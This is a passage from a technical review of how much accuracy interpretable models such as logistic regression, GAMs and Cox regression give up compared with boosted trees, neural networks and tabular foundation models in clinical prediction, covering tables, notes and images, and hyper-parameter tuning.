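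- **Rarity of the outcome.** They trained on 10,000 patients and reduced the number with the outcome from one in six to one in 501, which leaves about 20. Every type of model became less accurate, and the best traditional model fell more sharply once fewer than about 200 patients had the outcome.

These experiments do not show how the accuracy gap between interpretable models and black boxes changes, because the "best traditional model" may be logistic regression at one point and boosted trees at another. The comparison across the 13 tasks is cruder, but it keeps the two groups separate.

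### Ensembles won all twelve tasks

*Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve standard methods with the foundation model TabPFN 2.5. The twelve tasks come from eight public data sets with 788 to 139,528 patients and 15 to 1,877 variables. Five tasks concern survival or death among colorectal cancer patients in one Brazilian registry. The others include kidney cancer survival, cardiac amyloidosis (protein deposits in the heart) and inherited hearing loss. The rarest outcome affected 2.5% of patients and the most common 72%.

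Logistic regression and a single decision tree were among the twelve methods, and neither came first on any task. The best standard model was always an ensemble of trees:

| Best standard model | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| LightGBM | 6 |
| scikit-learn's gradient boosting | 4 |
| CatBoost | 1 |
| Random forest | 1 |

This is good evidence that tree ensembles usually have some advantage over the simplest interpretable models, but it is weaker than twelve wins suggest because the five Brazilian tasks use largely the same patients. It also doesn't show how large the advantage is. The article gives the AUROCs for individual standard models only in its supplement. According to its main text, the traditional models generally had either lower AUROCs or longer running times.

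The researchers put logistic regression at a disadvantage by replacing every missing number with −9 and every missing date with 1 January 1900. If tumour sizes range from 5 to 100 millimetres, for example, a decision tree can separate the −9s from the real sizes with one split and learn that patients with a missing measurement have a different risk. Logistic regression must fit one straight line through all the values, so it has to treat a missing size as a tumour smaller than any real one. The distortion is greater for dates, which the models received as days since 1900, so a missing date became 0 while a date in 2010 was about 40,000.

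A missing-value indicator would have let logistic regression correct for this, but Shaktah and colleagues describe none. An EBM could also have handled it, because its step-shaped curve can give the value −9 its own level of risk. Some of the ensembles' advantage may therefore come from how missing values were coded rather than from interactions that an interpretable model cannot represent. Pham and colleagues filled gaps with averages and similar values, which distorts a straight line less but still leaves the model without a record of which values were missing.

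### Differences between interpretable models

Billa and colleagues examined how much the choice of interpretable model matters on 216 real data sets from a general collection. They included no black boxes. They tested nine methods on the 137 data sets with numerical outcomes and seven on the 79 with yes/no outcomes. Each method had up to 50 tuning trials per training split.

For numerical outcomes, the models differed considerably in accuracy. The EBM and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, were the most accurate. A GAM built from small neural networks and a regression with polynomial terms came next, and the plain linear models were the least accurate.

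For yes/no outcomes such as death, the ranking of the models largely disappeared. The EBM had a slight lead, most other models had overlapping scores, and only naive Bayes, which treats the inputs as independent within each outcome group, was clearly worse on most tables. Billa and colleagues also tried to predict which model would perform best from properties of the data, such as the number of rows or the overlap between the two outcome groups, but this worked only for numerical outcomes. An analyst who wants the best interpretable model for a clinical outcome therefore has to try several.

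Their results may understate the differences on hospital data. They dropped columns with more than 30% of values missing and then deleted every row that still had a missing value, which removed any information carried by missingness. They also scored yes/no predictions mainly with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall at a single cut-off and does not measure how well a model ranks the patients on either side of it.

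Zhao and Welsch trained models on heart-disease data and then deleted half of the values in the test set. The AUROC was 0.763 for logistic regression and 0.837 for an EBM. When they instead added noise to the numerical inputs, it was 0.812 and 0.858. In this test, the gaps between the two interpretable models on damaged data were several times larger than the gap between the EBM and a black box, XGBoost, on intact data, where the EBM scored only 0.013 lower.

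Some interpretable methods also predict much less accurately than others. The k-nearest-neighbours method predicts from the outcomes of the most similar past patients, and a doctor can review those cases. On eICU sepsis, Pham and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.795 for this method, against 0.940 for logistic regression. A study with k-nearest neighbours as its only interpretable model would report a gap of 0.188 to XGBoost, more than four times the gap for logistic regression.

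The method improved to 0.971 after the researchers trained a neural network to determine which patients count as similar. A doctor could still read those patients' records but could no longer follow why the network had selected them, which makes this version a black box by the definition used here.

### Generalized additive models against black boxes

Comparisons that include GAMs mostly find smaller gaps in accuracy than comparisons with logistic regression. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) tested nine kinds of GAM on ten data sets from health care, criminal justice, finance and retail, with 500 to 250,000 rows. XGBoost and two versions of the EBM were the most accurate on average. Four of the GAMs differed by less than 0.002 in average AUROC.

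The study limited XGBoost's trees to a depth of three, so each tree could combine at most three inputs. A less restricted search might have found a more accurate black box. The average also includes both medical and non-medical data, so a tie or an advantage on the non-medical data could hide a gap on the medical data.

In a larger study, *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026) compared seven kinds of GAM with seven other commonly used models on twenty general data sets. They ran 68,500 fits, or about 245 for each model on each data set. They conclude that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data, which supports Rudin's claim that accurate models need not be black boxes. However, black boxes could still have a small average advantage, or a large one on a few data sets, and most hospitals need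 to know the size of the gap on data like their own.

Billa and colleagues drew on this comparison in choosing which GAMs to test. They say that the EBM and the GAM made of small neural networks were among the models in it with the best available combinations of accuracy and readability.

*Neural Additive Models* (2020) introduced one GAM of this second type and found it about as accurate as the EBM. *Improving Neural Additive Models with Bayesian Principles* (2023) tested a later version on 270 patients with suspected heart disease. The table shows prediction errors averaged over five folds, with standard errors, where lower is better:

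| Model | Error |
|---|---|
| New additive neural network | 0.33 ± 0.02 |
| Logistic regression | 0.39 ± 0.04 |
| LightGBM | 0.39 ± 0.04 |
| EBM without two-input terms | 0.40 ± 0.02 |
| EBM with ten two-input terms | 0.41 ± 0.03 |

The most accurate model was interpretable, but its lead over LightGBM is weak evidence that it is better, because the researchers had designed it themselves and the sample is small. As Pham and colleagues also found on small tables, boosting did no better than logistic regression. Adding interactions did not help either, as one would expect with so few patients.

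Two results reported earlier give a rough idea of how much of the gap between logistic regression and black boxes a GAM would close on larger data. In Selbæk and Hammer's comparison, GAMs closed half of the gap between linear models and black boxes. In Koike's diabetes test, an EBM improved on logistic regression by 0.006. If a GAM also closed about half of the gap on the tasks with more than 100,000 rows, the median gap would be about 0.02 instead of 0.043. This is a guess based on other data sets, and the share could differ because it depends on whether the black box gains from curves or from interactions.

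Points scores, such as the one for hospital falls, probably lose more accuracy than GAMs do, so a hospital that can run software could consider a GAM before settling for a points score.

### Time until an event, and calibration

Many clinical studies predict the time until a patient dies or relapses. Some patients leave the study first, so their exact times are unknown. The usual interpretable model for such data is Cox regression. It adds up weighted inputs, as logistic regression does, but each coefficient describes how an input multiplies the rate at which the event occurs. The usual measure of accuracy is the concordance index, which corresponds to AUROC. It is the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the patient with the earlier event has the higher predicted risk.

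Shamsutdinova, Stamate and Stahl (2025), in *Balancing accuracy and Interpretability*, used repeated nested cross-validation to compare Cox regression with a random forest and a neural network adapted to survival times. The black boxes were more accurate on simulated data with nonlinear relationships or interactions when there were at least 500 patients. They were also more accurate on imaging data and on clinical data with very many variables.

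On ordinary clinical tables, black boxes were only minimally more accurate than interpretable models. In some cases, a Cox model with a penalty that removes weak inputs closed much of the gap and took far less time to compute. Part of the apparent loss of accuracy from using a simple model can therefore come from fitting it without a suitable penalty.

The researchers also combined the Cox model with each black box, which improved the black boxes' calibration. If the combined model predicts clearly better than the Cox model alone, the Cox model has left out nonlinear effects or interactions that affect survival. If it doesn't, a black box has little to add. A hospital that already uses a regression can run this check to see whether replacing it is worthwhile.

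Recent benchmarks on yes/no outcomes largely omit calibration. Shaktah and colleagues concentrated on AUROC and running time, and Pham and colleagues leave calibration and tests at other hospitals to future work. Pham and colleagues used data from several health systems, but trained and tested each model within the same database. A black box that wins such a test is better at ranking patients like those it was trained on. Its lead, like an interpretable model's, may not hold at a hospital that records different measurements or treats patients differently.

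### Foundation models on clinical tables

If tabular foundation models were clearly better than boosted trees on clinical data, choosing an interpretable model would mean losing more accuracy than older comparisons suggest. In its developers' tests, the foundation model TabPFN beat the strongest earlier methods by 0.13 to 0.19 in normalised AUROC. On that scale, the worst method on each data set scores 0 and the best scores 1. If the methods' AUROCs on one data set range from 0.80 to 0.82, a normalised gain of 0.15 is a gain of only 0.003 in AUROC.

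TabPFN did much less well on clinical data. Shaktah and colleagues found that it beat the best standard model on two of twelve tasks and lost on ten, with most differences within 0.02. The comparison put TabPFN at some disadvantage, because on each task it was compared with whichever of the twelve methods had scored highest. The intervals around the differences come from resampling only the training patients, so they understate the uncertainty. At the median, TabPFN took 5.5 times as long to run as the best standard model, even though it had a powerful graphics processor and the standard models did not.

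Earlier clinical studies disagree. Of the 21 that Shaktah and colleagues list, seven favoured TabPFN, seven favoured other methods, and seven had results that depended on the task. The researchers suspect that differences in data preparation and tuning explain much of the disagreement.

In the benchmark by Pham and colleagues, an older version, TabPFN 2, was close to logistic regression on the eight public tables listed above, with an AUROC between 0.007 lower and 0.016 higher. It did far worse on the two eICU tasks, with an AUROC of 0.821 against 0.940 for sepsis and 0.641 against 0.922 for urinary infection.

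This is probably because the eICU tables are too long for such a model to read in full. Other foundation models first retrieve a short list of similar patients, up to 1,024 in this benchmark. In a table with hundreds of columns, two patients can look similar because they share many values unrelated to sepsis. When the outcome is rare, most of the retrieved patients lack it. AWARE addresses both problems by learning which columns matter for the outcome and giving patients with the outcome more weight during training. It raised the foundation model TabDPT's score on eICU sepsis from 0.961 to 0.990.

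Foundation models have changed quickly since these tests. According to *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut, 2026), TabPFN 3 can handle up to a million training rows, whereas the Nature study of TabPFN 2 showed that model's advantage on tables of up to 10,000. *Tabular Models Benchmark* (Kalelioğlu, 2026) used Elo ratings, as in chess, to rank 13 models on 19 general data sets with 435 to 48,800 rows. The newest foundation models came out far ahead. TabPFN-3.5 was rated 1,363, compared with 673 for LightGBM and 554 for logistic regression. On the usual Elo scale, TabPFN-3.5's 690-point lead over LightGBM means winning about 98% of the time.

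An Elo rating depends on how often a model wins, not by how much, so a lead of 0.001 on every data set would produce a very high rating. The data sets are also not specifically clinical, and the ranking places XGBoost slightly below logistic regression, while most results on large clinical tables show the reverse. Even so, the ranking is a reason to treat the clinical findings about foundation models as provisional, because neither of the two large clinical benchmarks included TabPFN 3 or its successors. If these models keep even part of that lead on hospital data, the gap to interpretable models will be larger than the one measured so far.

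Foundation models also show how hard it is to rely on post-hoc explanations. For cardiac amyloidosis, Shaktah and colleagues used SHAP to rank the inputs of TabPFN and of other models with similar accuracy. TabPFN typically shared seven to ten of its top 20 inputs with each of the others. They described this as moderate to high agreement, but half or more of the top inputs shown to a doctor would typically change if another model replaced TabPFN. The rankings came from at most 20 test patients, so some of the disagreement may be due to chance.

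### The gaps side by side

The table lists the gaps in AUROC from this section and from the studies described earlier. For the benchmark by Pham and colleagues, it uses the best of the 14 existing black boxes on each task and leaves out the kidney data and AWARE. For the models tested, the rows with logistic regression give an upper limit on the accuracy lost by using an interpretable model, because none of those comparisons shows how well a GAM would have done. The rows with GAMs estimate this loss more closely, but are mostly based on smaller or partly non-medical data.

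| Study | Patients or rows | Best interpretable model included | Best black box | Gap in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pham and colleagues, three small tables | 383 to 839 | Logistic regression | LightGBM or a foundation model | 0.003 to 0.006 |
| Pham and colleagues, five medium tables | 9,105 to 50,000 | Logistic regression | Neural network or foundation model | 0.008 to 0.044, median 0.017 |
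| Pham and colleagues, five large tables | 101,766 to 318,438 | Logistic regression | Mostly boosted trees | 0.005 to 0.057, median 0.043 |
| Shaktah and colleagues, twelve tasks | 788 to 139,528 | Logistic regression or a single tree | Boosted trees on eleven standard-model comparisons, random forest on one | Not given in the main article |
| Shahzad and colleagues, 20 IVF studies | Varies | Logistic regression | Best machine-learning model in each study | Median 0.028 |
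| Ganjkhanloo and colleagues, hospital falls | About 34,000 admissions | Recalculated points score | XGBoost | 0.03 |
| Selbæk and Hammer, eight tables, three of them medical | 270 to 768 in the medical tables | GAM with smooth curves | Average of four black boxes | 0.017 |
| Zhao and Welsch, three medical tables | Varies | EBM without two-input terms | XGBoost | 0.001 to 0.013 |

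## What happens when tables are combined with notes and images

The accuracy gaps measured so far come from tables, where every column already means something to a doctor. Notes and images have no such columns. A pixel in a chest X-ray has a brightness but no clinical meaning, and what the word "effusion" says about a patient depends on whether "large" or "no" comes before it. A doctor could read every coefficient of a logistic regression with one coefficient per pixel and learn nothing about the patient. Rudin's claim that interpretable models lose almost no accuracy covers only data with meaningful columns, so we can't assume it holds for notes and images.

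Raw notes and images have to be converted into something interpretable, nearly always by a neural network. How much accuracy is lost therefore depends on where the opaque part of the calculation ends and the interpretable part begins. Researchers can extract named findings and add them to the table, reduce each data type to a single risk score, or build a network that shows how much weight it gives each data type.

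### Named findings as extra columns

Hospitals already extract findings by hand whenever a radiologist looks at an image and writes down what it shows. Language models can now do something similar with written notes. Chaiken, Khowal and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Extubation Failure Prediction with LLM-Derived Features from Respiratory Therapy Clinical Notes*, used one to help predict which patients would die or need a ventilator again within seven days of coming off it. This happened to a fifth of their 3,243 patients. The method has four steps:

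1. The researchers, advised by lung specialists, defined 15 findings that respiratory therapists record in their notes, such as the strength of the cough and the amount of sputum.
2. A language model read each patient's notes from the last 12 hours on the ventilator. For each finding it chose a value from a fixed list, which included an option for "not mentioned".
3. The researchers dropped unreliable and redundant findings and turned the rest into nine columns of numbers. For cough strength, for example, strong became 1, weak became −1 and "not mentioned" became 0.
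4. They added these columns to the vital signs, laboratory values and ventilator settings, and fitted logistic regression and gradient boosting.

With logistic regression, only the second step is opaque. A doctor can't follow how the language model reads a note, but can compare its answer with the note. The language model's F1 score on 200 notes that the researchers labelled by hand was 0.99 for thick sputum and 0.80 for a weak cough.

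The new columns raised the AUROC of logistic regression from 0.729 to 0.749 on 646 test patients. Gradient boosting fitted the training patients better but did not outperform logistic regression on the test patients, so using the interpretable model caused no measurable loss of accuracy. However, only about 130 of the test patients had the outcome, so a difference of 0.02 in either direction could be due to chance.

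An earlier study did find a gap between models fitted to extracted findings. Bisercic, Nikolic and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Medical Diagnostics with Structured Data Extraction by Large Language Models*, had a language model fill in a table from medical reports. They then compared models fitted to that table with text classifiers, which are neural networks that read the reports directly:

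| Task | Records | AUROC, better of logistic regression and a single tree | AUROC, XGBoost | AUROC, best text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 917 | 0.947 | 0.998 | 0.951 |
| Inpatient or outpatient care | 718 | 0.682 | 0.719 | 0.671 |
| Hepatitis | 589 | 0.946 | 0.997 | 0.844 |
| Stroke | 110 | 0.787 | 0.792 | 0.748 |

XGBoost scored 0.005 to 0.051 higher than the interpretable models. These gaps are uncertain because the data sets are small, and an AUROC of 0.998 from eleven findings is suspiciously high. A GAM might have narrowed the gaps, but the study did not include one.

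The text classifiers outperformed the interpretable models only on heart disease, by 0.004. This comparison favors extraction because clinicians had written the hepatitis and stroke reports from an existing table, so those reports contained little that would not fit in a table.

The accuracy of the extraction depended heavily on the instructions. When the language model received descriptions of the heart-disease findings and one worked example, 57% of its answers were correct. Guidance on how to infer each finding raised this to 91%, and an automatic check that sent errors back for correction raised it to 98%. On the three larger data sets, the AUROC of models fitted to the extracted table differed by at most 0.012 from that of models fitted to the correct table. On the stroke data, where 92% of the answers were correct, the difference reached 0.039.

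A list of findings can't capture everything in a real note, and K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson (2025) measured how much predictive information is lost in *ClinStructor*. They had a language model answer the same 50 questions about every patient's admission note, then trained smaller language models to predict death from either the answers or the full note. The best AUROC was 0.869 with the answers and 0.882 with the full notes. When a different language model wrote the questions and answers, the figures were 0.860 and 0.889. Extraction therefore lowered AUROC by 0.013 to 0.029. The final predictor was a black box in both cases, so this range excludes any further loss from using an interpretable model.

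The usual alternative to named findings is an embedding, a list of several hundred or more numbers that a network produces from a note or image. The numbers have no individual meaning, so a regression fitted to them cannot be interpreted even though its form is simple. Embeddings are not always more accurate. In *Scaling Clinician-Grade Feature Generation from Clinical Notes with Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), predictions from named findings that a group of language-model programs chose and extracted had an AUROC of 0.761, compared with 0.771 for findings that clinicians extracted by hand and 0.691 for the baseline features alone. Every type of embedding in the study did worse than the automatically extracted findings.

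A concept bottleneck model can use the raw data only through a short list of named concepts. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (2024) describes a hospital that already had a model for predicting readmission in heart-failure patients from a table. The researchers kept that model's risk prediction as one input and added four concepts from the notes. Substance dependence, for example, was often in the notes but rarely in the table. The AUROC improved to 0.64, which is still low. Four clinicians rated the new concepts 2.5 out of 3 on average for clinical relevance, while concepts from other methods averaged at most 2.1.

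A doctor can correct a wrong concept and see how the prediction changes. *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), a paper on a severe form of lung failure, counts this as a main advantage but warns that a language model may invent findings. Concepts can also leak information. If the model passes on "weak cough: 0.73" instead of yes or no, the decimals can carry information about the outcome that the label doesn't describe.

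### One risk score per data type

An analyst can also let an opaque model summarise each data type as one number, rather than name findings, and keep only the final combination readable. *Multimodal Cancer Modeling in the Age of Foundation Model Embeddings* (Song, Borjigin-Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to predict survival for 7,982 patients across 32 types of cancer. Separate pre-trained networks turned the microscope slides, gene activity and pathology reports into embeddings, which the researchers compressed to 256 numbers each. A Cox regression on each embedding gave one risk score per data type, and a second Cox regression combined the scores.

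They measured accuracy with the concordance index (C-index), the counterpart of AUROC for survival times. Each embedding alone scored about 0.75, and a model using only cancer type, age, sex, race and ethnicity did about as well:

| Inputs | C-index |
|---|---|
| Cancer type and demographics | 0.747 |
| Slides, genes and reports | 0.788 |
| Slides, genes, reports and demographics | 0.795 |
| All of these and cancer type | 0.793 |

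The gain of 0.048 over the simple table probably overstates what embeddings contribute, because the table left out tumour stage. Pathology reports often give the stage or the details that determine it. A language model could extract the stage as a named finding, which an interpretable model could then use directly.

The weights in the final regression are hazard ratios. A ratio of 2.19 for the report score means that a patient whose score is one standard deviation higher has 2.19 times the death rate, if the other scores are equal. The ratio for the slide score is 2.05. A patient one standard deviation above average on both therefore has about 4.5 times the death rate of an average patient (2.19 × 2.05).

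These weights are simple, but readers can easily misinterpret them. The slides, genes and reports also contain information about the type of cancer, so its effect is counted several times across their scores. The ratio for cancer type is below 1 (0.64) because it offsets some of this repetition, not because having a deadlier type of cancer lowers the risk of death.

The fitting procedure may also have distorted the weights. Song and colleagues fitted the second regression to risk scores for the same patients they had used to fit the first regressions. A score based on 256 numbers overfits its training patients, so the second regression may have given it too much weight. Using scores for held-out patients would avoid this.

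Language models introduce errors here too, which a reader can't spot from the risk score alone. Song and colleagues had a language model summarise the pathology reports first, which raised the C-index of the report score from 0.694 to 0.752. When they checked 40 summaries, 24 needed correcting. One described a patient in their forties, whose age was blanked out, as a one-year-old. The corrections did not change how well the scores separated high-risk from low-risk patients, but 40 patients are too few to rule out an effect.

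Adding up scores leaves out interactions between data types, such as a shadow on an X-ray that matters more in a patient with a fever. *Additive Large Language Models for Semi-Structured Text* (2025) applies the additive approach within a single note and reports accuracy competitive with black-box language models on three clinical tasks. A doctor can see how much each part of the note contributed to the prediction, but not how the language model calculated that contribution.

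### Networks with a visible weight for each data type

Some networks allow data types to interact but keep track of each combination separately. Hooman, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Routing for Interpretable, Robust, and Auditable Clinical Prediction*, built one for intensive-care patients with hourly measurements, notes and chest X-rays. Of its ten routes from the data to the prediction, three use one data type each, six use an ordered pair and one uses all three. The pairs are ordered because using the notes to interpret an X-ray is a different calculation from the reverse.

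For each patient, route $r$ produces a list of numbers $e_r$ and an activation $\alpha_r$ between 0 and 1. The network also assigns each route a coefficient $R_r$ for the outcome in question, and the ten coefficients add up to 1. It then combines the routes:

$$d=\sum_{r=1}^{10}R_r\,\alpha_r\,e_r$$

A final layer turns $d$ into a risk. The doctor sees the product $R_r\alpha_r$ as the route's weight. For example, a route with a coefficient of 0.15 and an activation of 0.8 has a weight of 0.12. The weight shows how much the route counted, but not whether it raised or lowered the risk, or what in the X-ray or note was responsible. The network is still a black box by the definition used here.

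On 6,677 stays, the routing model predicted death with an AUROC of 0.80, against 0.70 to 0.77 for four other ways of combining the data. All four were neural networks that used the same encoders and training settings, so the result shows that routing can improve a black box. It doesn't show whether an interpretable model would be less accurate. Using the same settings for every network may also have favoured some designs over others.

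The researchers tested whether the weights could be trusted by removing one data type at a time. For acute stroke and related conditions, the network had put 40% of its weight on a route that combined X-rays with notes. Removing the X-rays lowered the F1 score only from 0.61 to 0.60, while removing the notes lowered it to 0.12. Hooman and colleagues suspect that the network relied on certain keywords in the notes. A doctor might have questioned the weight because a chest X-ray doesn't show the brain, but only the removal test showed that the X-rays hardly mattered.

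### Separating the effect of data from the effect of the model

Studies often compare a regression fitted to a table with a neural network that also receives notes and images. The network then differs from the regression in two ways, and its lead can't be attributed to either. Separating the two effects takes four models, tested on the same patients. The AUROCs in this example are invented:

| Inputs | Best interpretable model | Best black box |
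|---|---|---|
| Table only | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Table, notes and images | 0.84 | 0.87 |

A study that compared only the top-left and bottom-right models would report a gap of 0.07. Adding notes and images to the interpretable model accounts for 0.04 of this (left column), and the black box's advantage in accuracy on the same data accounts for the other 0.03 (bottom row). That advantage is 0.02 on the table alone (top row), so adding notes and images increased it by 0.01.

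Adding a black box that uses only the extracted findings would further split the accuracy loss in the bottom row. The accuracy gap between this model and the black box that reads the raw notes is the loss from information discarded in extraction, which K and colleagues measured. Bisercic and colleagues measured the loss from the model's form, which is the gap between the added black box and the interpretable model. The two results can't simply be added because they come from different patients and outcomes.

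In a French study of heart failure, adding text to tabular data improved predictions of death within three months of discharge. *Is Clinical Text Enough?* (El Khettari, Barthet and colleagues, 2026) used 2,254 hospital stays, 11% of which were followed by death in that period. Logistic regression on 41 tabular variables had an AUROC of 0.790, and combining its prediction with one from a text model raised this to 0.838. In a paired comparison across the five folds, the gain was 0.043, with an interval of 0.020 to 0.070.

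Part of this gain may come from timing. The table contained values from admission, while doctors wrote the notes throughout the stay, so the notes could describe how a patient had responded to treatment. A table with later laboratory values might have captured some of the same information.

The same study offers partial evidence on how the model's form affects accuracy. With the 41 variables and an embedding of the notes as inputs, logistic regression reached 0.819. The neural networks, most of which also used embeddings of medical terms in the notes, reached 0.758 to 0.815. All were less accurate than the combination of two separate predictions. Hooman and colleagues found that combining predictions was less accurate than routing, with AUROCs of 0.72 and 0.80. It therefore remains unclear whether data types need to interact inside a network, and the answer may depend on the number of patients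 and the outcome.

Few studies fill all four cells. In the table below, a model that includes an embedding counts as a black box even if its last step is a regression:

| Study | Interpretable, table only | Black box, table only | Interpretable, with notes or images | Black box, with notes or images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaiken and colleagues, ventilator | 0.729 | Not above 0.749 | 0.749 | Not above 0.749 |
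| El Khettari and colleagues, heart failure | 0.790 | – | – | 0.838 |
| Song and colleagues, cancer (C-index) | 0.747 | – | – | 0.795 |
| Hooman and colleagues, intensive care | – | – | – | 0.80 |
| Yu and colleagues, intensive care | 0.854 | 0.878 | – | 0.894 |

The last row comes from *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Multimodal Public Electronic Health Records* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which used 73,181 intensive-care stays to predict death in hospital. Replacing hourly averages of the vital signs with a neural network's embedding of them raised the AUROC by about 0.02, slightly more than adding the notes did. Someone who compared only the AUROCs of 0.854 and 0.894 might have attributed the whole gain to the notes.

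For stays longer than three days, the same replacement raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.841, while notes added only 0.012. The larger gain may overstate how much accuracy a readable model gives up, because the network also received indicators for missing values, which the hourly averages lacked. The study describes no minimum length of stay. If a patient left within the first 24 hours, the remaining hours were empty, and the network could have learned from the indicators that the stay was short. A regression with the same indicators could have learned this too.

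The studies that include an interpretable model use a fairly simple one, and none of the five in the table fitted a GAM. Other studies include no interpretable model for comparison. *MoMA* (Gao, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), for example, used language models to turn X-rays and laboratory results into written summaries that a doctor can read. Another language model then made the prediction from the summaries and notes, and was compared only with other neural networks. One task was to detect unhealthy alcohol use from notes and laboratory values, where a regression on the laboratory values and a few extracted findings would have been an obvious comparison.

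*Challenges and proposed solutions in modeling multimodal medical data* (Farhadizadeh, Weymann and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies, most from before late 2023. In 39 of them, a network merged the data types into a shared internal representation before making a prediction. Studies that addressed interpretability mostly used post-hoc explanations such as SHAP. The reviewers found it hard to compare methods across studies because data, outcomes and validation differed. Only 19 of the 69 studies both provided code and used a public data set.

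### Patients without notes or images

Many patients lack one of the data types, and how a study handles these patients affects every result in the comparison. *Knowledge-Enriched Structured EHR Features for 30-Day Hospital Readmission Prediction on MIMIC-IV* (2026) notes that readmission models based on text depend on discharge summaries, which do not exist for every admission. A model that uses only the table can make a prediction for every patient.

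The simplest way to handle missing data is to keep only patients with complete data, but these patients may be unusual, because an X-ray, like a laboratory value, exists only if somebody ordered it. Hooman and colleagues used 6,677 stays, less than a tenth of the number Yu and colleagues counted in the same database. A difference in accuracy between interpretable and black-box models measured on such a group may not apply to the rest of the hospital's patients.

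Selecting patients in this way can also make notes and images look more useful. In Chaiken and colleagues' study, 77% of patients had a note from the last 12 hours on the ventilator. Adding findings from the notes raised the AUROC by 0.019 in models that used all patients and by 0.051 in models trained only on patients with notes. Yu and colleagues found that images had little influence on predictions in the full data but much more among patients who had every data type.

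Researchers who keep patients without notes in a study must choose what to give the model in place of each missing note. Chaiken and colleagues used 0 for every unmentioned finding. For breath sounds, 0 also meant "normal", so neither the regression nor the boosted trees could use that column to distinguish patients with normal breath sounds from those with no note. An indicator for each missing data type would give both kinds of model this information.

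To measure what notes add, researchers have to train a separate model for each combination of inputs. Hiding a data type from a finished network does not show how well a model trained without it would do. Hooman and colleagues trained a network to predict death, using only patients who had measurements, notes and X-rays. When they hid the notes and X-rays, the network's AUROC was 0.76. When they hid only the X-rays, it was slightly lower, at 0.74, even though the network had more information.

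## How hyper-parameter search changes which model wins

Two research teams can compare the same two models on the same patients and inputs and still disagree about which is more accurate, because they put different amounts of effort into choosing the models' settings. Boosted trees have many hyper-parameters, and some combinations predict badly, whereas logistic regression has few, and most settings give similar results. The measured loss of accuracy from using an interpretable model therefore depends on how many settings the researchers try for each model and which settings they allow.

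### Grid, random and Bayesian search

In grid search, an analyst lists a few values for each hyper-parameter and tries every combination. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2022) point out in *PyHopper* that five values for each of eight hyper-parameters make almost 400,000 combinations, so a grid is practical only for two or three.

In random search, a program draws each hyper-parameter's value at random from a range, and the analyst decides how many draws to make. Nine random draws test nine learning rates, while a three-by-three grid of learning rates and tree depths tests only three. This helps when the learning rate matters much more than the depth.

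Bayesian search uses the results so far to choose the next setting. It fits a model that estimates the score of each untried setting and the uncertainty of that estimate, then tries a setting whose estimated score is either good or very uncertain. According to Lechner and colleagues, this works less well early on, when there are few results to learn from.

The choice of tuning method may not matter much on clinical tables. *Comparison of methods for tuning machine learning model hyper-parameters* compared several ways to tune models that predict which patients will need the most care and have the highest costs. All of them improved discrimination and calibration over the untuned models by similar amounts. The researchers suspect the methods performed similarly because the dataset had many patients, few inputs and a strong signal. They advise people whose data have fewer patients or more inputs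 to check for themselves.

### Why more tries raise the best score

Suppose an analyst draws settings at random, and let $F(v)$ be the share of settings that score at most $v$. A single try scores at most $v$ with probability $F(v)$. The best of $n$ tries scores at most $v$ only if all $n$ of them do, which has probability $F(v)^n$. The expected best score is therefore

$$E[\text{best of } n]=\int v\;d\!\left(F(v)^n\right)$$

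The best score found in $n$ random tries can only stay level or rise as $n$ grows. Each try has a 95% chance of missing the best 5% of settings, so the probability that every try misses them is $0.95^n$, which is 21% with 30 tries, 8% with 50, and less than 0.01% with 200.

Hyper-parameter search raises a model's score more when the score varies more between settings. If the scores follow a bell curve, the expected best of 50 random tries is 2.25 standard deviations above the average setting. For example, if AUROC has a standard deviation across settings of 0.010 for boosted trees and 0.002 for logistic regression, the best of 50 tries is expected to score about 0.022 higher than a single random try for boosted trees and 0.004 higher for logistic regression.

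That difference is enough to change the winner. In this invented example, the average setting scores 0.805 for logistic regression and 0.795 for boosting:

| Tries for each model | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | Lead of boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.805 | 0.795 | −0.010 |
| 6 | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.000 |
| 10 | 0.808 | 0.810 | 0.002 |
| 30 | 0.809 | 0.815 | 0.006 |
| 50 | 0.809 | 0.817 | 0.008 |
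| 200 | 0.810 | 0.822 | 0.012 |

With the same data and the same two models, the regression would lead by 0.010 if a team tuned neither model, and by 0.014 if it gave only the regression 50 tries. If the team gave only boosting 50 tries, boosting would lead by 0.012.

Real scores often do not follow a bell curve. *Evaluation of machine-learning models to measure individualized treatment effects* (2025) tried 200 settings for each of two neural networks that predict survival times, in simulated trials of 10,000 patients. The best 60% of settings came within 5–8% of the lowest loss, while the worst 10% had losses about 35–50% higher. With scores like these, the first few tries bring most of the gain because they are enough to avoid a bad setting. If 60% of settings are good, three random tries will include at least one good setting 94% of the time. But the researchers used a form of Bayesian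 search, which concentrates on promising settings, so random draws would probably be good less often.

The formula also treats each score as exact, although the highest validation score is partly luck.

### Studies that tune only one side

Uneven tuning in clinical papers sometimes favours interpretable models and sometimes favours black boxes. *Development and validation of an interpretable predictive model for mismatch*, a study of growths in the bowel wall, describes logistic regression as having no tunable hyper-parameters. The researchers fitted it once and tuned all the other models by cross-validation. But logistic regression has settings to tune if the analyst adds a penalty, non-linear terms or interactions, and leaving these out favours the black boxes.

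*A comprehensive simulation study evaluating the predictive performance* compared Cox regression with machine-learning models that all used default settings. The researchers ran each scenario 1,000 times and lacked the computing power to tune the models each time. They acknowledge that default settings can predict less well than tuned ones, so this design favours the regression. To check the effect of tuning, they separately tuned the models with 100 random tries on samples from the Swedish stroke register.

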